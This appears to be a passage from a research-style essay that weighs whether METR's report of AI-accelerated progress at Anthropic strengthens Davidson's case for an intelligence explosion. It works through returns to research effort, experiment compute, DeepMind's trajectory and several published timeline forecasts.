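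Davidson calls the update small because, if AI labour explains most of the speed-up, easier progress can explain little of it. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, all other factors together contributed a factor of about 1.14. Even if none of that came from extra effort, the same growth in effort bought only about 14% more progress, so someone who had estimated the return at 1 should raise the estimate to 1.14. The new estimate would be 1.38 if AI caused half of the acceleration, and 1.9 if AI caused none of it. Davidson therefore says that people who doubt stage 1 should update more on stage 3.

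### A burst or a lasting change

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the easier progress will last, but the easy gains from a new method can run out.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, explains why this might happen with reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. Increasing that amount tenfold adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds another 83%, and the one after that makes the total more than five times as large. The gains therefore require little extra compute until reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the total, and then they require as much as any other scaling.

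The post found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months instead of every 7, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old rate.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe two other ways to get a temporary "growth spurt". First, some improvements have a low limit. For example, if a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Second, progress on one part of a process can leave another part as the bottleneck. If two steps cost $50 each and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 to $55. Making that step another ten times cheaper saves only $4.50 more. Either kind of spurt can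 happen when AI does the research, so even a speed-up due entirely to AI may not last.

While it lasts, a burst looks the same as a permanent rise in returns. Suppose effort doubles every year, the return is 1, and software therefore doubles every year. Then software doubles twice a year for two years. This table shows the number of doublings per year under three explanations, with *b* = 0.6:

| Explanation | During the two fast years | Just afterwards | In the long run |
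|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of ideas unrelated to the usual ones | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Burst that uses up ideas researchers would have found later | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Permanently higher returns | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To distinguish them, someone would have to compare the pace of progress with the growth in effort once the new method is in full use. Otherwise, rising effort could hide the end of a burst.

This may have happened at Anthropic. If progress was 1.9 times as fast throughout, and AI caused, say, 40% of the acceleration at first and 80% by October 2026, the speed-up from other factors fell from 1.47 times to 1.14 times. AI labour would then have taken over as a burst from the other factors faded. But if the overall pace rose during the year, the other factors may have contributed just as much at the end as at the start.

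#### What Epoch's analysis shows

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis covers the earlier acceleration, which came with reasoning models in 2024. For three of its four measures, the best fit was the pair of lines described above, with a one-time jump as well as a steeper trend.

The steeper trend is evidence against a single jump, but not against a two-year burst, because reasoning models had existed for less than two years. Several other accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

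The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that companies haven't targeted with reinforcement learning. If research effort had become more productive in general, progress should have sped up there too. The result suggests that the gains came from one method, on tasks that suit it. This is weak evidence, though, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

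Evidence of a slowdown was mixed by early 2026. One commenter on the time-horizon post thought that growth in the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time had returned to its earlier, slower rate after OpenAI's o3 model. Another pointed out that the usual 50% measure showed no clear slowdown. Anthropic's own index was still climbing quickly in October 2026, but its trend had steepened about a year later than OpenAI's, so if this is a temporary burst, it would also end later. If Anthropic's progress stays this fast through 2027 without a matching rise in research effort, a burst will be a much less plausible explanation.

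For now, "a bit stronger" is about as far as the evidence goes.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers had tried to measure the returns to research effort before METR's report. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed for software, but inconclusive on whether returns are high enough for explosive growth.

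The study's best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose playing strength is easy to track over time. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, takes from it a λ of about 0.4, so doubling the number of developers would raise the pace of progress by only 32%. (This isn't the return itself, which also depends on *b*.)

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI used a similar method in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They took existing estimates of how fast software had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and measured research effort by the number of papers in each field. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of the return range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1 (0.73 to 2.09 and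 0.38 to 2.71).

The data behind these estimates are thin. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, not a series of yearly measurements. The average λ across the three fields is 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with people duplicating each other's work, or with the 0.4 from Stockfish. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that they can't estimate the individual exponents precisely from these data, and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

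A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does the same for inference efficiency, or how little compute a trained model needs for a given task. This suits the question because inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. The paper combines four estimates into a growth rate of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff grew at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, so the return is just under 1.1. The most direct of the four estimates, based on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, would give 1.36 on its own, but it comes from a small set of models over a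 short period.

Dividing the growth rates works only if progress is steady. If effort suddenly grows three times as fast, software progress lags behind, and the ratio makes returns look much too low. During a burst of progress, they look too high. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so recent growth in effort at the leading companies is probably far from steady. The method therefore can't simply be applied to METR's figures for the past year.

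Small differences in the return matter a lot. Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates that each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months and nothing else slowed progress, software would be improving ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

### Why past data can't separate labour from compute

That calculation leaves out compute bottlenecks, and the estimates behind it come from years of growing compute, whereas Davidson holds compute fixed.

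Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show the difficulty. Between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Since both inputs grew steadily together, nobody can tell from these trends how much each contributed. Every row of this table fits the growth rates equally well:

| Labour share *s* | Return to total effort | Return with compute fixed |
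|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The last column is the return multiplied by the labour share, *s*. If doubling software is worth as much as doubling labour (*a* = 1), progress accelerates only if that product exceeds 1, which requires a labour share above about 0.84.

Ho and Whitfill based compute's share on OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. The share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. They settled on two thirds, which leaves a third for labour.

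With that share, all of their estimates fall to a third of their original size, which puts them below 1. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software would then take 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time. Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 is more favourable to Davidson's argument. With it, the three estimates based on papers are between 0.66 and 1.05.

A company's budget shows how much each input matters only if the company divides its money well. Otherwise, Cunningham and colleagues note, it reflects what the company *believes* each input is worth. A better test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper one would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

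The estimates may also be too low. Chan and colleagues point out that most of them ignore improvements made after pretraining, which would include reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures leave out academic research, which they think has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimated return.

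The uncertainty about labour's share is much larger than Davidson's update on this stage. Raising every figure in the last column by 14% wouldn't move any of them across 1.

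## Whether hiring or experiment compute explains the speed-up instead

Davidson has an answer for readers who doubt that AI labour sped Anthropic up. It works like a piece of accounting:

1. Anthropic's progress became faster.
2. Progress comes out of the loop's three stages.
3. So anyone who denies that models supplied more labour than expected must think that labour or effort achieved more than expected.

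An intelligence explosion becomes more likely whichever stage turns out stronger. In Davidson's words, a sceptic about AI labour has to "update upwards on at least one of the stages".

The second step is the problem, because Anthropic also hires people and buys chips. If it began adding either one faster than before, progress would speed up even if every stage were only as strong as everyone had thought. In the newsletter version, Davidson added an exception for this case, in which non-AI inputs such as hiring or experiment compute "also sped up significantly". The exception applies only if those inputs grew faster than their earlier trend, because Anthropic's staff and chips had been growing for years and that growth was already part of the old pace.

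The argument also assumes that the faster pace was a surprise. Mowshowitz, who found METR's results unsurprising, changed his views only slightly because he had already changed them a lot.

### Hiring is too small

METR had Anthropic's staffing data, and Cotra says the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. But at least one researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

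If the benefit of headcount grows with its square root, as Tadepalli assumes, having twice as many researchers as the trend predicts is equivalent to everyone working 1.41 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 1.21 times as fast and overall progress about 1.14 times as fast. By coincidence, 1.14 is also the entire factor left for causes other than AI under METR's guess of 80%.

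Hiring would have to produce a speed-up of about 1.7 to replace AI as the main explanation, which would take roughly 14 times as many researchers as the trend predicts. Even if researchers never got in each other's way, it would take 3.7 times as many, an increase METR could hardly have missed in the staffing data. Hiring is a plausible minor cause, and perhaps an important one in late 2025, but it isn't a reason to reject Davidson's argument altogether.

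### What extra experiment compute could explain

Experiment compute is a much better candidate than hiring to explain the speed-up. Tadepalli's explainer had largely endorsed METR's findings, but on 22 November he wrote that he had become less and less comfortable with it. Both his calculation and Cotra's had assumed that experiment compute stayed on trend. METR had excluded faster growth in training compute as the cause, but "conspicuously did not rule out" experiment compute.

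Suppose Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the trend predicts, with everything else unchanged. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be

$$2^{0.45} \approx 1.37$$

times as fast. Tadepalli gives a figure of 1.24 for overall progress. The difference arises because Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall progress to growth in training compute, and that third continues at its old pace:

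$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.37 \approx 1.24$$

Tadepalli's wording, that compute "grew at twice its trend level", could be misread as saying that the growth rate doubled. The figure of 1.24 fits twice the expected amount of compute. If compute normally quadrupled each year and its growth rate doubled, Anthropic would have 16 times as much after a year, or four times the expected amount, and overall progress would be almost 1.6 times as fast.

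A factor of 1.24 is too small to explain a doubling, but it leaves a smaller part of the speed-up to attribute to AI. The next table starts with the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR credits to AI and attributes part of it to experiment compute instead. The last column divides the credit on a logarithmic scale, as in the second method for METR's 80%, and keeps the other 20% unchanged.

| Experiment compute relative to trend | Uplift AI must supply | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
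|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 45% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 4.9 | 1 | 0% |

AI's share drops below half once experiment compute reaches about 1.8 times its trend. The required uplift also becomes much easier to believe. An uplift of 2.1 is close to what METR measured when it gave people a newer model for a fixed task, whereas accepting 3.7 requires some trust in the redacted evidence.

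So the more Anthropic's compute exceeded expectations, the weaker Davidson's accounting argument becomes. With twice the expected compute, software progress would still be about 1.5 times as fast for reasons that must lie in some stage of the loop. Extra compute would remove the need for any update only if Anthropic had nearly five times the expected amount, or a little under three times if METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right.

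### Would Anthropic have bought the chips?

Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" if it hadn't. When researchers become more productive, each additional chip becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. Tadepalli developed this argument in the 28 November post on R&D compute.

The reasoning is standard economics. In Greenblatt's formula, the progress gained from one more chip is proportional to

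$$\left(\frac{\text{labour}}{\text{experiment compute}}\right)^{0.55}$$

If AI doubles the labour, an extra chip adds 1.46 times as much progress as before. If the price of chips stays the same, the company should keep adding them until compute has also doubled, which restores the original ratio of compute to labour. Software progress is then twice as fast, with a factor of 1.46 from labour and 1.37 from compute. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%.

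Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute and leaving 20% unexplained. AI's share would be even smaller if labour matters less than Greenblatt thinks. It would be about 27% with a labour exponent of one third, the value Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget.

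The calculation assumes that the price of experiment compute is constant. Anthropic can get more by buying chips or taking them from training and from customers, and both become harder as it adds more. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts that a constant price is probably unrealistic, but calculates that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. Greenblatt's formula gives the same number. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with every doubling.

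It is hard to know whether 2.5 is too steep. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 the company's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate of growth, a company can give experiments a larger share of its chips without cutting anything else. If experiments had a fifth of the total and their share doubled within a year, everything else could still triple instead of quadrupling. But METR's finding concerned the growth of training compute, which apparently didn't speed up but may not have slowed either. If it hadn't slowed, the extra compute for experiments would all have had to come from compute that could have served customers, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

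Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust its compute allocation. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since he expects leading labs to think about their allocation every month. For AI to account for 80% of the speed-up, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment. In the formula, labour would then be about 2.8 times its old level and experiment compute about 1.4 times its trend.

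That outcome seems less shocking if most of the uplift is recent. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, so Anthropic didn't have a full year to respond to the labour it had by October 2026. To respond in time, it would have had to order chips in 2025 for a level of productivity few people expected, or reallocate existing chips within a few months.

The staff interviews give mixed evidence. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, which suggests that they run many more experiments, though these may be small. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If Anthropic had added compute in proportion to labour, chips should have been no scarcer than before. This researcher's experience fits better with labour having grown faster than compute, at least for coding.

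METR found no bottleneck in experiment compute, but this doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, which is that Anthropic can simply add more. The published list of data that METR received mentions training compute but not experiment compute. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and METR may have seen figures that Anthropic then redacted.

No public series shows how Anthropic's experiment compute has grown. You's figures cover all the company's spending on compute, including serving customers. Anthropic's own snapshot covers a single week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, from 13 to 20 July, about 12% of its AI research compute went to AI-driven research and about 6% to safety work. Those shares are compatible with every row of the table.

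Without data, the incentive argument makes it unlikely that experiment compute stayed exactly on trend, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular number. About 1.5 times the trend, which would mean AI accounts for about 60% of the acceleration, is at least as plausible as full adjustment.

### Who gets the credit for the extra chips

METR and Tadepalli could both be right. Suppose a farmer buys a tractor that halves the time ploughing takes, then buys a second field, and the harvest doubles. In one sense the tractor caused the whole increase, because the farmer wouldn't have bought the field without it, but half of the wheat grew on the new land.

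METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra chips because Anthropic would not have added them without AI. Tadepalli considers this the charitable reading. Crediting AI this way is correct for estimating how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI. It also works for forecasting the near future, provided that Anthropic can keep buying chips as its researchers become more productive.

The choice also matters for the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which in Cotra's summary covers acceleration from automated research "rather than acceleration in compute or other inputs". Compute that Anthropic added because of AI fits both descriptions. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could attribute the acceleration to the extra chips, and an outsider could reply that the company bought them because of AI.

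For his second conclusion, though, Davidson asks whether the loop would keep accelerating with compute held fixed, so any speed-up that came from extra compute shouldn't be credited to AI.

### A nearer date without a stronger loop

Take the stronger loop from the worked example, where *a* = 1.5 and software growth accelerates by 17% per doubling. Suppose someone chose that value of *a* because AI labour seemed to explain all of the 1.7-fold speed-up. If experiment compute was really twice its trend, labour explains only about 57% of the rise in software progress (again on the multiplying scale), and *a* falls to about 0.85. With the other numbers unchanged,

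$$a s \lambda - b = 0.85 \times 0.55 \times 1 - 0.6 \approx -0.13$$

and growth slows by about 9% per doubling. The same observed speed-up now points to a fizzle.

Full automation still comes sooner, because the extra experiments have already produced better models. So someone who accepts all of Tadepalli's argument can still accept much of Davidson's update towards shorter timelines, while rejecting a good part of his update towards an intelligence explosion being more likely.

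If Anthropic could keep adding chips in proportion to labour, the condition would change to *a* × λ > *b*. In this example 0.85 is greater than 0.6, so growth would accelerate. But a company can move only so many of its existing chips to experiments. If experiments start with a fifth of its compute, their share can double only twice, to four fifths. After that, the supply of new chips limits how fast the loop can go. Software progress might therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, with no sign of this limit during the first two doublings.

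Some of the increase in AI labour may also come from extra compute rather than better models. A company can get more labour from the same model by using more chips to run more copies or let each one think for longer. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that runs its internal coding models shows how quickly a company can shift compute to its agents. If Anthropic did something similar, part of its additional labour came from that shift and not from the rise in its models' scores. Davidson's stage 1 should count only the labour that better models supply on the same hardware, which would lower *a* even if experiment compute had stayed on trend.

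Tadepalli also concludes that his account favours regulations that restrict research compute. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping it. If extra chips caused much of the speed-up at Anthropic, a cap would remove more of it than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

### Google DeepMind's return

Other companies offer a rough check, because a lab that reached the frontier without much research automation would show how far other inputs can take it. Tadepalli thinks Google DeepMind is such a lab. Six months earlier, the public model to judge it by was Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Anthropic had Mythos Preview and OpenAI had GPT-5.5 Pro. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. Tadepalli had also expected it to stay behind, reasoning that better internal models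 would keep its rivals ahead.

By late November, two new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, were doing very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli hadn't seen a good explanation of how DeepMind caught up while using weaker internal models, and took its return to the frontier as evidence that AI uplift isn't yet critical to progress there.

DeepMind's account from October gives him some support. As Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had climbed at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. So a lab can produce a lot of AI-written code without measurably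 speeding up its progress. But "more compute" may mean a larger training run, which METR has ruled out as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

DeepMind's steady index is hard to reconcile with its comeback. If DeepMind had kept gaining about 15 points a year while Anthropic gained 29, the gap between them should have widened by seven points in six months. Instead, the gap between their public models narrowed. Perhaps DeepMind had been slow to release good models, or Anthropic's real lead is in models the public hasn't seen. Tadepalli accepts that an internal gap probably remains. Anthropic's index may also overstate its acceleration, which would fit the lower estimate of 1.4. A lab that is behind can also copy methods that others have shown to work, so catching up may need less research than leading.

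In an interview published on 29 November, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This gives a different impression from the October report but doesn't strictly contradict it. AI could be doing much of the work while the overall pace stays the same, for example because ideas are getting harder to find. The lab's newest models may also have changed things since the report. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but it is a reason not to treat October's finding as DeepMind's final position.

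DeepMind could eventually provide a good test of Davidson's first stage. If higher scores bring more research labour, DeepMind's researchers should speed up once they have worked for some months with models as capable as Anthropic's. The October report came too early to show this, because much of the work it covered must have relied on weaker models. If DeepMind's pace is still unchanged in mid-2027, it will seem more likely that something particular to Anthropic caused its speed-up, and experiment compute will be one of the first explanations to check.

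## How far the report should move a forecast

In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it about 50% likely that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating. They put *r*, which has to exceed 1 for that to happen, at "around 1, and possibly slightly higher". If his view hadn't changed much by November 2026, Davidson was still near 50% when he read METR's report. He calls the report "definitely evidence that there will be accelerating progress", though not overwhelming evidence, and gives no new probability. Something like 60% to 70% would fit his words, because he adds that the question could still go either way, which would be an odd thing to say at 90%.

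A simple calculation gives a similar range. If a speed-up like Anthropic's was twice as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one heading for a fizzle, a forecast of 50% should rise to 67%, and a forecast of 20% should rise to 33%. A likelihood ratio much above two is hard to defend, because a feedback loop slightly too weak to sustain acceleration would also have sped up progress by now.

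The strengths of the three stages multiply, so doubling one of them doubles *r*, which would take almost anyone whose estimate started near 1 well past the threshold. Davidson's forecast moves less than this suggests, despite a "much stronger" first stage, mostly because compute might become a bottleneck later. Suppose someone sees a 35% chance of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration however good the AI researchers were. If their overall forecast started at 50%, they must have thought an explosion 77% likely without such a bottleneck. Evidence about research labour might raise the 77% to 95%, but the overall chance would then be only 62%, and it could not exceed 65% even if the 77% rose to 100%. METR's findings about today's labour barely change the 35%.

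### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project moved much further. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

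The *AI 2027* forecasters say METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence. They calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level their scenario reaches five months later. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts put the chance of that speedup by November below 4%.

They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

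| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if there is a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
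| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and the second relies on self-reports, which may be too high. The methods aren't independent, since several start from the same year of data at the same company.

The earliest date comes from the full model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different guesses about unknown quantities such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In a typical one of these, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, and automation keeps speeding up research from there. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the forecast later, because it implies slower growth than these futures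 usually have.

This filter can only find explanations that the model already contains. If something happens that had a very low probability in the model, some of the model's unusual settings may be right, or the model may be missing something. The filter also takes the factor of 1.7 as given. If Anthropic's extra experiment compute produced much of the speed-up, the filter keeps the wrong futures and the forecast is too early. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

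Davidson says he feels less bullish than they seem to be. Their table includes his toy model, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software alone can drive an explosion. So he may well agree with them about how fast an explosion would be, and doubt only whether one will happen.

That doubt matters most for their forecast of expert-level AI in every field. The middle of their range gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the Superhuman AI Researcher has a 70% chance of arriving that year, to pick a number for illustration, then Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to follow before the year ends in five out of seven of the cases where it does. That requires very fast progress after full automation, with little time lost to a shortage of compute. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* does allow for such delays. Its simulations range from an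 explosion within months to a fizzle that ends only when more compute arrives. Davidson seems to take the fizzles more seriously.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thinks that on a naive reading it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. The "within a year" figure for superintelligence depends on the acceleration compounding, which Cotra considers reasonable to expect by default.

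How much compounding would it take? Call the progress Anthropic used to make in a year an "old year". At twice the old pace, the next old year takes six months. The following ones could each take longer, the same time, or less:

| Time for each old year, compared with the one before | Old years of progress in the next 12 months | In the next 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 120% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
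| 90% | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 2.6 | Unlimited |
| 50% | Unlimited | Unlimited |

(In the last row, six months plus three plus one and a half and so on adds up to exactly a year. "Unlimited" really means that progress becomes so fast that the sum stops being useful.)

Nobody knows how many years of progress at the old pace superintelligence would take. If the answer is five, and the first of those years' progress now takes six months, superintelligence arrives in just under a year if each later step takes 50% as long as the one before, in two and a half years if every step takes the same time, and in nearly four years if each takes 120% as long. A forecast of one year therefore requires each step to be much shorter than the last, but Davidson is still unsure whether the steps would keep getting shorter at all once AI does the research on a fixed supply of chips.

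We can't tell from METR's data which row is right. Its estimate of 1.9 is an average for the whole year after October 2025, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end. Another year of data might not help much either. The rows for 120% and 90%, one of which describes a fizzle and the other an explosion, differ by only about a quarter of an old year after 12 months, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's current estimate.

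### People who started in different places

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the largest public changes of mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's report as evidence, but he had already been changing his mind for three months, largely because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers.

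Mowshowitz (2026) changed his views little and ended up with a similar forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people are now making an update they should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their pace for months. He also worries that some are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

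But people had good reason to discount what the companies said about themselves, and METR's judgment gave them new evidence. Mowshowitz's point also applies better to Davidson's first conclusion than to his second. Companies' statements that research is going faster are a reason to expect automation sooner, but even if true, they don't show whether the loop would keep accelerating.

### From AI research to every other field

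The Tadepalli post from 22 November argues that METR's report has no bearing on the last part of an intelligence explosion, when AI that is superhuman at research has to become superhuman at everything else. Many people with long timelines think this is the hard part, and someone who expected progress to stall there has no reason to change their mind.

A lack of suitable training data is the most likely obstacle. Software is unusually good training material because a model can write a program, run it and find out within seconds whether it works. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can be sure why. Feedback on this kind of work may become available only after companies have used AI widely to do it. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to take a firm position.

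ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tried to estimate how much difference it would make, using a model derived from the one by Lifland and colleagues. An AI research project runs small experiments, scales up the best result, and hopes that better scores mean a model that is more useful in practice. Practice at scaling up gives clear feedback, so AI's judgment about it improves quickly. The link between scores and real value is harder to check, so AI's judgment about that improves only a sixth as fast. With these assumptions, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. If both kinds of judgment improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027.

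In this model, the bottleneck delays the outcome by 20 months but doesn't prevent it. The sixth is an assumption, and a lower value would presumably mean a longer delay. The hard-to-check skill is also part of AI research itself in this version, so Tadepalli's separation doesn't fully hold. If AI can't tell which improvements are real, that would delay full automation too.

There are some good replies to Tadepalli. Getting better data is part of AI research, so automated researchers would work on that too. They could design simulations, find ways to learn from fewer examples, or run many copies of a model in real jobs and combine what they learn. Davidson has also argued that data shortages would slow an explosion without preventing one. Mowshowitz expects an AI that can take over AI research to lead quickly to one that can do everything.

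These replies explain how AI might get past the obstacle, but METR's report adds nothing to them. The AI Futures Project had itself recognised that its December 2025 model left out data bottlenecks and converted skill at AI research into general ability only "very roughly". Lifland moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for both data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model. Tadepalli's objection is therefore a good reason to put less weight on the 35% to 65% forecast than on the one for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and to move less towards expecting an explosion in Davidson's full sense than towards expecting faster AI research.

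### Sceptics of an explosion

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2024 study of returns to research effort, has longer timelines than the AI Futures Project. Someone with long timelines can still think an early explosion is possible. To use invented numbers, a forecaster's median date for full automation could be 2045 while they give a 15% chance to an explosion before 2029.

A 15% chance within about two years is high for an event this large, even though the median alone could be read as a dismissal of the whole idea. Both numbers would be reasonable for someone who thinks the current burst of progress will either lead to full automation in the next few years or run into an obstacle that is hard to overcome.

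The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam made a more detailed case against an explosion in September, about six weeks before METR published. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI output bring sharply diminishing returns, and that ideas get harder to find. Companies therefore need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and may also need better AI.

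Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report weakens this claim considerably, even though a doubled pace is far from runaway growth. It weakens the rest of his case much less. If Anthropic needed several times as much research labour to double its pace, as Cotra and others infer, that would be consistent with sharply diminishing returns.

Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is a harder problem for Davidson. Naam thinks the loop would need to be five times stronger to produce an explosion, which implies an *r* of 0.2 if his measure of strength is comparable to *r*. If METR's report persuaded him that the first stage is twice as strong as he had thought and the third is 14% stronger, his *r* would rise to about 0.46, still less than half of what an explosion requires. He could accept most of Davidson's reasoning and still think an explosion very unlikely.

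The best reply is that 0.2 was probably already too low. The OpenAI data that Ho and Whitfill used gave 0.32 with compute fixed and labour's share at a third, and higher values with a larger labour share. Forethought's central estimates were around 1. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that everyone needs better data. METR's report provides some of that data, but Anthropic's redactions limit how much it can help settle the argument.

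Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog Noahpinion, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He doubts the question matters much in practice, because he thinks AI by 2040 will "look godlike" either way.

### Much faster progress without an explosion

Davidson also expects automated research to speed up progress a lot even without an explosion. In *Speed-up calculator*, he offers a way to estimate by how much, assuming compute keeps growing at a constant rate.

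The speed-up has two sources. The first is that research labour starts to grow with the supply of compute. A company today can add researchers only as fast as it can hire them, but after automation it can add AI researchers by adding chips and improve them with larger training runs. The second source is the feedback loop. If *r* is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and together the rounds multiply the pace set by the first source by 1/(1 − *r*).

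In the growth model used earlier, the result is

$$\text{speed-up of software} = \frac{s\,\gamma\, g_C + (1-s)\,g_C}{s\, g_L + (1-s)\,g_C} \times \frac{1}{1-r}$$

Here *s* is labour's share in research effort, $g_L$ is how fast the number of human researchers grows today, and $g_C$ is how fast compute grows. γ (gamma) converts growth in compute into growth in AI research labour.

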